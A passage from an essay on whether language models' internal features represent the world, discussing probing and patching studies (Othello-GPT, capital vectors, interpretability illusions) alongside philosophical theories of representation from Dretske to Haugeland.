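The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe that reads m and t has to compute am + bt + c and get a positive number for black and a negative one for white. The results for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the results for the two white cases. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no linear probe of m and t can get all four cases right. A linear probe can still read m by itself.

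Someone who used only linear probes for black and white would have missed a board state that the model encodes almost perfectly. Those labels come naturally to a person watching the game, but they don't suit a model whose task is to find the next player's legal moves.

The linear directions also made the intervention much simpler. Instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer. They tried both flipping a disc and emptying its square, and counted errors as before:

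| Change to the board | No edit | Edit using the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Even so, the board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the right moves were readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. That would not be expected if the model always worked out the board before the legal moves. They suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of those are legal moves, the model can use a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Yet editing the board still worked in these late positions, leaving an average of only 0.112 errors. A successful intervention therefore shows that a state affects the output, but the model may also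 have other ways of reaching the same output.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including the much larger Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to predict two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. In some cases they could find one without using information about which activations came from the same position, and they report accuracy of up to 99% for this "unsupervised grounding".

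Yuan and Søgaard regard this as much stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. It is good reason to think the finding isn't peculiar to one small network. But models trained on the same games for the same task might have similar activations for several reasons, and aligning those activations doesn't alter them while a model runs. The comparison therefore supports the claim that these models encode the board, but the evidence that a model uses this encoding still comes from the interventions on Othello-GPT.

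### Capitals

Results from ordinary language models are less clear-cut. In the study of capitals by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, a vector that produced "Warsaw" for Poland produced "Beijing" for China. If the vector simply stood for "Warsaw", it should have produced "Warsaw" in both cases. The result suggests that the vector carries something closer to an instruction to go from a country to its capital.

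The 37% of cases in which the intervention had no effect are hard to interpret. The model may produce some capitals through a different mechanism, the vector may need to be slightly different for some countries, or the researchers may have added it at the wrong layer. In cases where the right capital rose in the ranking without reaching the top, the vector contributes to the answer, but something else must supply the rest.

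Merullo and colleagues also found that the mechanism was specific to tasks in which the model has to recall the answer from training, and that it did not play the same role when the answer was already in the prompt. In the Polish example, the copy of the model with a search tool would find "Kraków" in its prompt and would probably use a different mechanism to repeat it. Experiments on the vector for capitals therefore show how a model recalls what it learned in training, but may show little about how it would use new information in its prompt.

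### When a patch opens an unused pathway

A patch can change the output in the expected way without acting on anything that the model normally uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this happens with patches that replace the activations along one direction only.

Suppose a component has just two activations. The first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 for the Colosseum prompt, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is 0 for both prompts. This component plays no part in telling Paris from Rome. Swapping both activations between the prompts confirms this, because the second stays at 0 and the output doesn't change.

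Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The Eiffel Tower activations have a component of √2 along v and the Colosseum activations have 0. Replacing the second with the first gives

(0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The second activation is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and this changes what the later layers compute. If the change happens to make "Paris" more likely, the researcher has used information that the model doesn't use to activate a normally dormant pathway. She will wrongly conclude that she has found where the model encodes the city.

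Makelov and colleagues reported this illusion in a real language model, both when it chose the right name to finish a sentence and when it recalled facts. They connected the illusion in factual recall to fact-editing methods, which can change a model's answer by altering parts of the model that do not seem to store the fact. They also included an example where patching along a direction worked as it should, and did not conclude that the method is useless.

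In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that everyone would consider good, and a test based on it would reject them. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had observed to the way that team trained and evaluated its directions. The dispute is largely about how to recognise the problem and how often it occurs. The arithmetic above shows that it can occur, and swapping the whole component as well as the single direction is an easy way to check for it.

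The risk of activating a dormant pathway is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the output most, because that search will favour dormant pathways if any exist. The Othello directions are less suspect because Nanda and colleagues fitted them to predict the board and only afterwards tested whether intervening on them changed the moves. To explain the result, an accidental pathway would also have to produce the right legal moves for many squares and positions.

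### Information that the model leaves unused

Sometimes a probe can detect a distinction that the model's behaviour does not reflect. An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, used 3,369 questions, of which about 1,030 had no knowable answer. A linear probe could tell the two kinds apart with 97.4% accuracy (averaged over the two kinds) from activations just before the model began its reply. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question could be answered.

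The unanswerable questions that the model answered were, if anything, clearer cases than those it declined. On average, they lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the activations.

This result calls for caution because another small language model classified the replies as refusals or not, and a person spot-checked only a few. Nobody altered the activations, so the experiment cannot rule out that the information has some effect that other influences outweigh. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies unanswerable questions, such as a speculative or silly tone.

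*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) includes interventions. The task was to spot hazardous cases, and a linear probe on a Qwen model ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. In its own answers, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). The reported gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour seems to be the difference between these two percentages. They are different measures, so the exact size of the gap means little, but the probe was clearly much better at the task than the model.

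The researchers then tried to use the encoded information to improve the model's answers. One method used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many candidate features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but steering with them corrected none of the 79 misses. Another steering method corrected 19 of the misses (24%) but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

These failures fit the view that the model encodes the hazard without using it. They would also occur if the model used the information in a form that the steering did not reach, much as black and white were the wrong labels for Othello. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe the simplest way for information to go unused. One part of a layer's activations may encode some aspect of the world while later layers use only the other part. They add that,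 with thousands of activations, it would not be surprising if some linear probe could recover a simple property that the model never uses.

### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) organises these tests around the familiar conditions on representation (information, use and the possibility of error). Harding gives a test for each condition, to decide whether a model's activations represent a property of its inputs.

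The test for information is a probe whose average error on new inputs is low enough.

The test for use is an intervention Harding calls "ablate", which must make the activations less informative about the property while leaving everything else they encode unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. Both requirements are difficult to meet. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, so Harding asks that the intervention make every plausible probe for it less certain, where a plausible probe is one that reads the activations in a way the later layers could. Probes for other properties should give the same readings as before. Otherwise, a researcher trying to remove a noun's number might accidentally damage information about sentence structure and attribute the effect to the wrong property.

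In practice, researchers can train only a limited sample of probes and control for only a limited number of other properties. Harding accepts that this makes representation a matter of degree.

Her test for use would give the right result in the two-activation example. Removing the information from the first activation while leaving the second at 0 does not change the output, so the model does not use that information. The misleading patch worked only because it also changed the second activation. The same test could also settle the question about Llama. If removing the information about answerability left Llama's refusals unchanged, that would be good evidence that Llama did not use that information.

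The third test uses an intervention called "correct", which moves the activations towards the true value of the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. She shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again without changing other properties. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word.

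Many interpretability studies would be more convincing if they met these standards, but a state could pass all three tests without any connection to the present world. Harding's properties are properties of the input, such as whether "waltzes" is a noun in a given sentence, whereas a prompt about Poland doesn't determine which city is the capital today. Suppose the task is to name the current capital, and the capital moves to Kraków. On the day before the move, the activations carry the right information, and removing it makes the answer worse. On the day after, shifting them towards "Kraków" makes the answer better, so the test correctly detects a misrepresentation. But the researcher had to supply the new capital herself, so the test shows that the state can be wrong without showing that anything in the world would correct it.

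### What a patch leaves fixed

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have a notation that makes clear which part of the process a patch examines. Let w be the state of the world and α the process that turns it into an input x, such as a camera or a person typing. The first part of the network, f₁, turns x into activations z, and the rest, f₂, turns z into an output y:

x = α(w),  z = f₁(x),  y = f₂(z)

Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Its activations z encode its position on a floor plan, and the encoded position determines how it moves. A researcher who patches the robot replaces z with other activations z′ and compares the outputs f₂(z′) and f₂(z). If z′ encodes a position on the other side of the sofa and the wheels turn accordingly, she has good evidence that the robot steers by its encoded position.

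That comparison doesn't include w or α. As with the stuck thermostat, the test would give the same result if someone had disconnected the camera and fed in a matching frame from yesterday's recording, even though the robot would then be steering by that recording.

The Othello boards that no game could reach are an extreme case of the same thing. Researchers wrote these boards into the model's activations, and the results gave some of the best evidence that the model uses the board it encodes. The later layers depend on the encoded board however it came about. A patch can therefore show that a model's output depends on its internal state, but because it holds the world fixed, it cannot show whether that state depends on how the world is now.

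## Is the feature about the world, or about what people write of it?

Patching can show that a model relies on a feature without showing what the feature is about. The vector that takes a model from Poland to Warsaw might represent the relation between a country and its capital, or it might represent writers' tendency to put "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is". The two are hard to tell apart in a model whose training data, inputs and outputs are all text, because everything it learned about capitals came from what people wrote about them.

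### The octopus and the dictionary

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the sceptical case with a story that Williams retells. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, much as the other would have done. When the islander sends "coconut", she is referring to coconuts, but the octopus seems to have no way of connecting the signal to them. Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained on text alone is in the same position.

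Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. But current language models often answer that sort of question plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026). They therefore imagine an octopus that always answers plausibly. Its replies might still have only the meaning that the islander reads into them.

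Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this as a new form of a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols by rule. Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each string of unfamiliar characters is defined only by other strings. Language models compute with vectors, so the new version, the vector grounding problem, is how a vector could refer to something in the world without relying on a person to interpret it.

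People also use "grounding" for links from words to sensory images, to other words, or to a database of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière set these aside because each connects one representation to another, which leaves unclear how any of them connects to the world. For the same reason, they don't think a camera alone would solve the problem. A model could learn patterns in pixels just as the octopus learned patterns in signals.

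Whether the octopus's signals could be about coconuts depends on what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers have several theories of this, which lead to different conclusions about models limited to text. Philosophers disagree much less about whether a state needs contact with its object when the system uses it.

### Carrying information

Informational theories start from natural signs. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Fred Dretske gave this idea an exact form, on which a signal r carries the information that F when

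P(F | r, k) = 1 and P(F | k) < 1

Here F is a fact, such as that there is a fire, and k is what the receiver already knows. F is certain given the signal and k, but not given k alone. Goldstein and Levinstein say that informational theories typically require only a probabilistic connection. By that looser standard, they regard probing results as compelling evidence that a language model's activations carry information about the world.

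These theories have trouble explaining error. On the exact definition, a signal cannot carry the information that F unless F is true, so a state that meant exactly what it carried information about could never be wrong. Loosening the definition does not help much. Suppose cows put an animal into a certain state, and horses on dark nights do too. The state is then a better sign of "cow or horse in the dark" than of "cow". If it means whatever it indicates best, the animal was right every time, even though we would naturally say that the state means "cow" and that the animal was mistaken about the horses. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

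The same problem could arise in a language model. Suppose a latitude feature reads 49 degrees whenever the prompt mentions Paris, even in the occasional text about Paris, Texas, which is at about 34 degrees. Either the model has misplaced the Texan city, or the feature represents "the latitude of the Paris that writers usually have in mind" and is correct. A probe can't be used to tell which, because the researcher chose its labels.

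Dretske first proposed that a learning period fixes the state's meaning. During that period a teacher makes sure that only cows produce the state, and any later response to a horse counts as an error. Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution, which he called asymmetric dependence. If cows stopped producing the state, horses seen in the dark would stop producing it too. But if the animal's eyesight improved, cows would still produce the state and horses wouldn't. The state means "cow" because its connection with horses depends on its connection with cows, and not the other way round.

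Fodor's test gives an awkward result for a model that receives only text. Suppose a feature is active whenever the word "cow" appears in the prompt. Cows can influence the feature only through words, so if the word stopped activating it, cows would lose their influence too. But if English speakers began using "cow" for some other animal, the word would still activate the feature in the same model. The feature's connection with cows depends on its connection with the word, but not the reverse, so the feature seems to mean the word.

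One reply is that perception is also indirect. An animal sees a cow only through the light that reaches its eyes, yet few people conclude that the animal thinks about light. It can recognise a cow from many different patterns of light, and what those patterns have in common is the cow. Similarly, a feature that responded to "cow", "vache", "Kuh" and a description of a large animal kept for milk would be hard to identify with any one word. Researchers can test how widely a feature responds. A sceptic could still say that the feature tracks a pattern of use that these expressions share, but this is much less obvious than the claim that it detects the word "cow".

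Williams raises another problem for connecting a model's states to things in the world through words. A state might correlate with the word "coconut", and the word might correlate with coconuts, but a message about coconuts is poor evidence that there is one in the room. People often write about things that are absent, including things that are past, in the future, or never existed. Millions of sentences mention Napoleon, for example, though the people who wrote them were never near him. Williams considers this a significant hurdle and does not try to settle whether informational theories can overcome it.

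*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) offers a partial answer by arguing that connections through other people's language are no different in kind from many of the connections people have with the things they talk about. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been in contact with it, but people who have only read about it can still talk about it. They add that the world affects the arrangement of text as well as the choice of words. For instance, writers tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

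Text also tends to be better evidence of lasting facts than of the writer's surroundings. A message about coconuts is weak evidence that one is nearby, but a large collection of such messages is good evidence that coconuts grow on palm trees. People write "Warsaw" in sentences about Poland's capital largely because Warsaw is the capital, even if they are in Lima. The features that researchers have found for locations, dates and capitals concern such lasting facts. Informational theories therefore better support the claim that a model represents these facts than the claim that it represents the writer's surroundings.

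Dretske's exact definition comes close to requiring contact with the fact at the time of use. By that definition, a stopped clock carries no information about the time, even when it is right. Likewise, a feature for "Warsaw" in a model without tools carries no information about which city is Poland's capital today. At most, it carries information about which city was the capital when people wrote the training text.

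But this is a requirement for carrying information, and to explain error, informational theorists distinguished carrying information from having meaning. When an animal mistakes a horse for a cow, its internal state means "cow", although no cow is there and the state carries no information that one is. If that state can mean "cow" when no cow is there, another can mean that Warsaw is the capital of Poland at a time when nothing connects it to Poland.

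### Having the job of tracking something

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed in different ways, explain error through a state's history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because hearts still exist as a result of pumping having kept their owners alive. An internal state can acquire a function in a similar way, through evolution or learning. The state represents what it has the function of carrying information about.

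Neurons in the primary visual cortex, for example, respond to edges. This helped animals find their way around, and natural selection retained the neurons. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the sides of a triangle where the page is blank, and some of these neurons respond as if an edge were there. That response is an error because the neurons' function is to detect edges, and they have failed to perform it.

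In its final form, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) adopts both parts of this account. A state refers to something in the world if it stands in the right causal and informational relations to it, and if a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information. A text-only model can meet the informational condition through the people who wrote its training text. It is harder to show that training gives its states functions that involve the world, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that task depends only on text.

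Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward argument concerns what happens after this initial training. Developers train chatbots further to be helpful, harmless and accurate. In one common method, direct preference optimisation, judges compare two answers to the same prompt x. Call the preferred answer y⁺ and the other y⁻. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

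Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. The quantity falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable than it was before and the rejected answer becomes less probable.

If the judges choose purely on factual accuracy, activations that carry information about the facts help the model give the answers the judges prefer, so training tends to keep them. In their 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such states persist because they carry information that matters to success, and success here depends on how the world is. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to domains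 where the training emphasised accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think this process connects features to the world, but their critics think it connects them to people. The formula contains a prompt, two answers and a judge's choice, but no term for the fact itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the history of selection raises a serious difficulty for language models. It concludes that features from the initial training represent co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear together), and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in text and in their judgements of outputs. The paper does not take this to rule out competence, and holds that understanding, at least, does not require states directed at the world.

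Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related charge. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the essay cites work from February 2026.) He accepts that training selects among a language model's states, but argues that this selection is connected to the world through the people who rate the model's answers. When a frog snaps at flies, the same system that represents the flies goes hungry if it gets them wrong. A language model only has to satisfy its raters, who are the ones in touch with the world.

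Suppose Poland's capital moves to Kraków, and a judge who has not heard the news prefers the answer "Warsaw". Training then rewards this false answer as much as it would reward a true one. By contrast, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet gets no meal, whatever anyone believes about the pellet.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that models do depend on people for their connection with the world, but they think this explains how a state came to refer to something and does not show that it fails to refer. Most people's ideas about uranium also depend on others who know more. A judge's preferences aren't arbitrary, either. If she checks the answers, she would have preferred "Kraków" had Kraków been the capital. The fact therefore helps explain her choice, and her choice helps explain why training kept the state.

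Much of this disagreement is about which link in a chain of causes matters. The fact influences the judge's belief, the belief influences her choice, and the choice changes the weights. In the frog's case, the chain runs from the fly to a small dark shape to a pattern on the frog's retina. Shea picks out the fly, since frogs kept the habit of snapping at such shapes only because flies were food.

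By the same standard, a chatbot's habits persisted because judges approved of its answers, and false answers would have had the same effect if judges had approved of them. This favours the view that the states represent human beliefs, at least when judges rely on memory. The argument is weaker when judges look up each answer, because they then approve few false ones. It is weaker still when developers reward a model for writing a program that passes a set of tests, because the reward then depends on the test results rather than on anyone's belief about whether the program works. The answer may differ from one feature of a model to another.

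A reader of the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked what distinguishes a language model from a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers tune the controller until it works, so its internal states, like the model's, persist because they guide successful behaviour. A defender of teleosemantics can accept that the controller represents the temperature in some minimal way. But the controller's state depends on the current temperature, whereas a text-bound model may represent a thousand cities without responding to anything that happens in them.

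### Can predicting text be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that next-word prediction may sometimes give a model's states functions that involve the world, even without further training.

Their argument starts from efficiency. Suppose the training text mentions the capitals of 200 countries, each in the same 1,000 wordings. Memorising every sentence would take 200,000 entries, while learning the capitals and the wordings separately would take only 1,200. Since a network has limited room, training should favour a state that records the capital regardless of the wording, which means the network will have learned something that lies behind the text.

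However, what the network represents need not be a fact about the world. People have also described Middle-earth in many wordings, and a network would save just as much space by representing Middle-earth's geography separately from the sentences about it. The argument gives a reason to expect a model to represent something more general than particular sentences, but that could be a widely shared belief, true or false, as well as a fact.

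Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the claim most plausible for domains with strict rules, and their main example is the network trained on Othello moves. That network needed the state of the board to predict legal moves, and changing its encoded board changed its predictions. But in Othello the list of moves completely determines the position, so the text can't be mistaken or out of date about the board, as text about Poland can be. The best evidence therefore comes from a case where what the text implies and what is true hardly differ, while the dispute about language models is over what happens when they do.

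They also suggest that a model might acquire such functions during a single run. A model can often learn a task from several worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the task depends on facts outside language, the activations that help with it might acquire a function that also depends on those facts. This is a bold extension of the theory, because selection normally explains why something has persisted, and only the output persists after the run.

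### Ancestry and coupling

Cojocariu's other main argument is about what controls an internal state while the system is running. A fly controls the activity of a frog's detector as it crosses the frog's field of vision, and the activity stops when the fly leaves. Fires helped shape a language model's weights, because people encountered fires and wrote about them, but no fire controls the model's state while it runs. Cojocariu calls the frog's relation coupling and the model's relation ancestry, and he argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière confuse the two.

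He imagines settlers on Mars who bring along a model trained on Earth. Gravity there is 0.38 times Earth's, and outside is a deadly near-vacuum. The settlers soon change how they speak to fit these conditions. But the model may keep recommending that people step outside for fresh air, and it will keep its old associations until developers train it on text from Mars. A user could mention Mars in the prompt, and a good model would probably adjust its advice, but the prompt would then be the channel that carried the information.

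Coupling is very close to live dependence, and Cojocariu is right that a text-bound model lacks it for almost everything it describes. He also concedes that the causal chain from fires to weights is real. But it is doubtful that the lack of coupling counts against the model's states having content. On teleosemantic theories, a frog's detector that responds to a pellet still represents a fly, although no fly is controlling it. If these theories required coupling on every occasion, they would lose their explanation of error.

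Cojocariu goes further. He thinks a connection with the world has to begin in an organism's own experience, before any language, and that teleosemantics takes this connection for granted. If he is right, no training history could establish the connection, and no test conducted through language could detect its absence. His view is coherent, but evidence about a model's features cannot count for or against it.

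According to teleosemantics, a state can be about an object without being in contact with it when the state is used. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can likewise keep its function after it stops receiving information about its object.

### Mirroring the world

Structural theories, which Robert Cummins, William Ramsey and Shea have defended in different forms, start from the way a map works. The dots on a map do not look like towns, but the distances between dots match the distances between towns. More generally, suppose R is a relation between internal states and S is a relation between things outside. There is a structural correspondence if some mapping f pairs each state with a thing so that

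R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds

In practice the match is usually approximate, and R and S can be quite different relations. In rat brains, for example, certain cells are most active when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of the connections corresponds to nearness in space.

Researchers have found many correspondences like this in language models. In an early model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Williams also describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activations for colour words in three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with a standard three-dimensional chart of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to have similar activations, and the match was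 modest but statistically significant.

A correspondence alone proves very little, because almost any structure corresponds to something. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not therefore represent the asteroids. Defenders of structural theories therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this requirement into two tests, which he calls causal sensitivity and success relevance.

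The test of causal sensitivity is whether later processing responds to the internal relation. Shea's example of a failure is neurons whose slight differences in shade happen to correspond to something in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they do not represent anything. A structural theory is about relations between activations, so changing one activation in a language model and watching the output does not quite test it. The study of capitals comes closer, since the same step from country to capital worked for many countries. Williams speculates that the model may be comparing the step from France to Paris with the step from Poland to Warsaw. He also warns that a model sensitive to one relation, such as the difference between two vectors, may not be sensitive to others, such as distance in general.

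A match with an outside structure is success-relevant if the system does better at its task when the match is closer. This excludes the asteroids, because a frog catches no more flies when its brain activity matches the asteroids more closely. Whether a match is success-relevant also depends on what the task is, and therefore on facts outside the network.

A text-only model could pass the causal test without being engaged with the world outside language. Writers use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look. A model's activations could match the colours only because they match these patterns of use, which in turn match the colours. The model would then be exploiting the match with language, and the match with colour would be a by-product. Williams regards this as the main rival to the claim that the model represents the world.

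The two explanations make different predictions where what people write doesn't match the facts. Williams points to countries whose capital is not the city that people most often mention with them. In text, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit the true pairs of country and capital more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the pairs that are common in text. If the model exploits the match with the world, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second.

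She would need to know what counts as good performance. Like the defenders of teleosemantics, Williams looks to the model's training history. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives a high probability to what people actually write, true or false. For a chatbot trained on human preferences, success includes giving true answers. He notes that even a pure predictor might use real geography as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital and then shift its prediction away from it. So we can't tell from the task alone which correspondence the model exploits.

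The closest existing experiment he discusses is by Chen and colleagues, who used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to find the coordinates of cities, then shifted each city's activations along the directions the probes had found. Shifting them away from the correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

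This is good evidence that the models use something in those directions, but Williams gives two reasons why it is weaker evidence that they use a match with real locations. First, Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the true countries, but both models had been trained only to predict text, so the right standard is the probability of the text. Second, they adjusted only the match with real coordinates and did not compare it with any match to patterns in language. Cities that are close together may often appear together in text, so a shift along the map could disturb both matches.

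Williams cautiously concludes that a text-bound model could in principle exploit a match with the world, and he sees additional reason to expect this in models trained on human preferences. Nobody has yet done the comparison that would show it. His argument about preferences is also open to the dispute over raters, because a model might satisfy its raters by matching their beliefs without matching the facts any better.

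Structural theories explain error simply, as a failure of the match. They also make clear why contact at the time of use isn't necessary. Closing the footbridge makes the printed map less accurate, and visitors who rely on it do worse, but the map itself doesn't change.

### Content as a gloss

On Frances Egan's deflationary view, the question is less deep than it seems. She separates the mathematical function a mechanism computes from a theorist's everyday description of it. For example, part of the visual system takes in light intensities and finds where they change sharply. A scientist may say the result represents the edges of objects, because in our surroundings sharp changes in light usually come from edges. The function is part of the theory of how the mechanism works, while talk of edges is a gloss that helps people see how computing that function contributes to sight.

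Egan's view would treat a feature for latitude the same way. The feature is a number that the model computes from its input and combines with other numbers. Someone explaining how a chatbot answers travel questions may call it the city's latitude, while someone explaining how a model predicts the next word may prefer to call it what writers imply about the city's latitude. On Egan's view, both can be right. The view also doesn't require a special notion of error, since a mechanism can compute its function perfectly and still be wrong about the subject the theorist has chosen.

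Harding's tests resemble this approach because, as Williams notes, she is willing to stipulate the model's task. But Coelho Mollo and Millière want meaning that does not depend on an interpreter, and a gloss depends on one. On Egan's view, though, brains lack such meaning too, because describing neurons as representing edges is also a gloss. Neither the octopus's signals nor the islander's neurons would then refer to coconuts independently of an interpreter.

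Still, some descriptions of a feature are better than others, and which are better depends on facts about the model. If we describe a feature as "the current capital of Poland", we'll expect it to change when the capital moves. We won't expect that if we describe it as "the capital of Poland according to text written before the end of training". For a model without tools, the longer description gives better predictions, even if the shorter one is good enough for most purposes. After deflation, the remaining questions are how the state depends on the input and on the world, and how the output depends on the state. Researchers can investigate these questions without agreeing on a theory of content.

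Even if a theory treats content as more than a gloss, a feature's content may be hard to put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that a model might divide up the world in ways that suit its training and do not match any human concept. "Latitude" and "capital" would then be rough translations of what its features represent, and there might be no clear answer to whether a feature is about the world or the text.

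### A feature that is about Poland

But suppose the most ambitious claims are correct, and a feature in a text-bound model does represent which city is the capital of Poland. The move to Kraków shows how much follows from this. Here are three things the feature might mean, and what would make each false.

| What the feature means | When it becomes false |
|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital of Poland | The capital moves |
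| People generally believe that Warsaw is the capital | Most people hear the news |
| "Warsaw" is the usual continuation of "the capital of Poland is" | Most people write "Kraków" instead |

With the same prompt and weights, the activations are identical on all three dates. The feature's meaning determines when it becomes false, but not whether it changes. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that the feature is about Poland, it will be the first of the three to become false.

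Most of the theories allow this because they base meaning on something that can outlast contact with the world. Teleosemantics bases it on a history of selection, structural theories on a match that the system exploits, and Dretske's early theory on a period of learning. Fodor relies on how causes would operate in other circumstances, but he too allows a thought about cows when no cow is there. A state that meets any of these conditions can be correct or incorrect about the present world, but it is engaged with that world only if the world also affects it.

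The same holds for systems that have had much more contact with the world than a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robots, such as those that use Google's Gemini Robotics models, which learn from images, language and movements together. Some of these robots' internal states survive training because they help the robot act successfully on what its camera shows. This is a much better basis for representing objects than reading about them. If someone unplugged the camera, the states would keep the meanings they got from that history, but the robot would no longer be responding to what was in front of it.

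## Does representing something require contact with it?

Most theories of content allow for cases like that of the robot with its camera unplugged, but some philosophers and neuroscientists treat such cases as central. They hold that a state counts as a representation because it stands in for something that may be absent.

### Standing in for what is absent

The philosopher John Haugeland gave this view its best-known form in his 1991 essay "Representational Genera". According to Facchin's summary in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026), Haugeland defines a representational system as one that coordinates its behaviour with something not reliably present, because something else stands in for it. The stand-in must also belong to a general representational scheme. Facchin points out that this last condition makes the definition circular.

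A dog chasing a rabbit can steer by the sight of it. If the rabbit runs behind a hedge and the dog heads for the gap at the far end, no light from the rabbit reaches the dog, so something in the dog has to guide it as the sight of the rabbit did before. Haugeland's definition requires the rabbit to be out of sight only some of the time, so the same state could go on representing the rabbit when it comes back into view.

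Haugeland also separates content from what is actually there. In a note included in The Brains Blog's *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, he says the content is the object as the representation presents it, "whether it is that way or not".

In *Doing without representing?* (1994), Clark and Toribio used a similar idea to answer a growing movement that wanted to explain intelligent behaviour without representations. They granted that a robot or an insect can often act directly on a signal from its surroundings. But some tasks are "representation-hungry" because they concern something that sends no usable signal. It may be absent, like tomorrow's coffee, or what they call abstract, like the pope's belongings, which share no look or sound. Clark and Toribio's own example is macaques that avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming a high-ranking female. They keep avoiding it long after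 the grooming has stopped, so they seem to need some stored record of the grooming.

Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained such tasks without representations, not that they had proved the tasks require them. Facchin, who rejects representations altogether, replies that this challenge wrongly assumes that the environment generally lacks the information these tasks require. For instance, a shopper buying coffee for tomorrow can use shelves and labels as a guide. This reply may reduce the number of tasks that need a stand-in, but it would cover the macaques only if they had some equivalent of the label.

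Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes a mechanism that could work both with and without contact. When someone reaches quickly for a cup, feedback from the arm arrives late. Grush proposes that the brain sends a copy of each motor command to an emulator, an internal model of the body that predicts what the arm will do. The brain can then correct the prediction when the feedback comes in. In a simplified version with one quantity, such as the hand's position along a table, the two steps are

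p = r + e

r′ = p + K(s − p)

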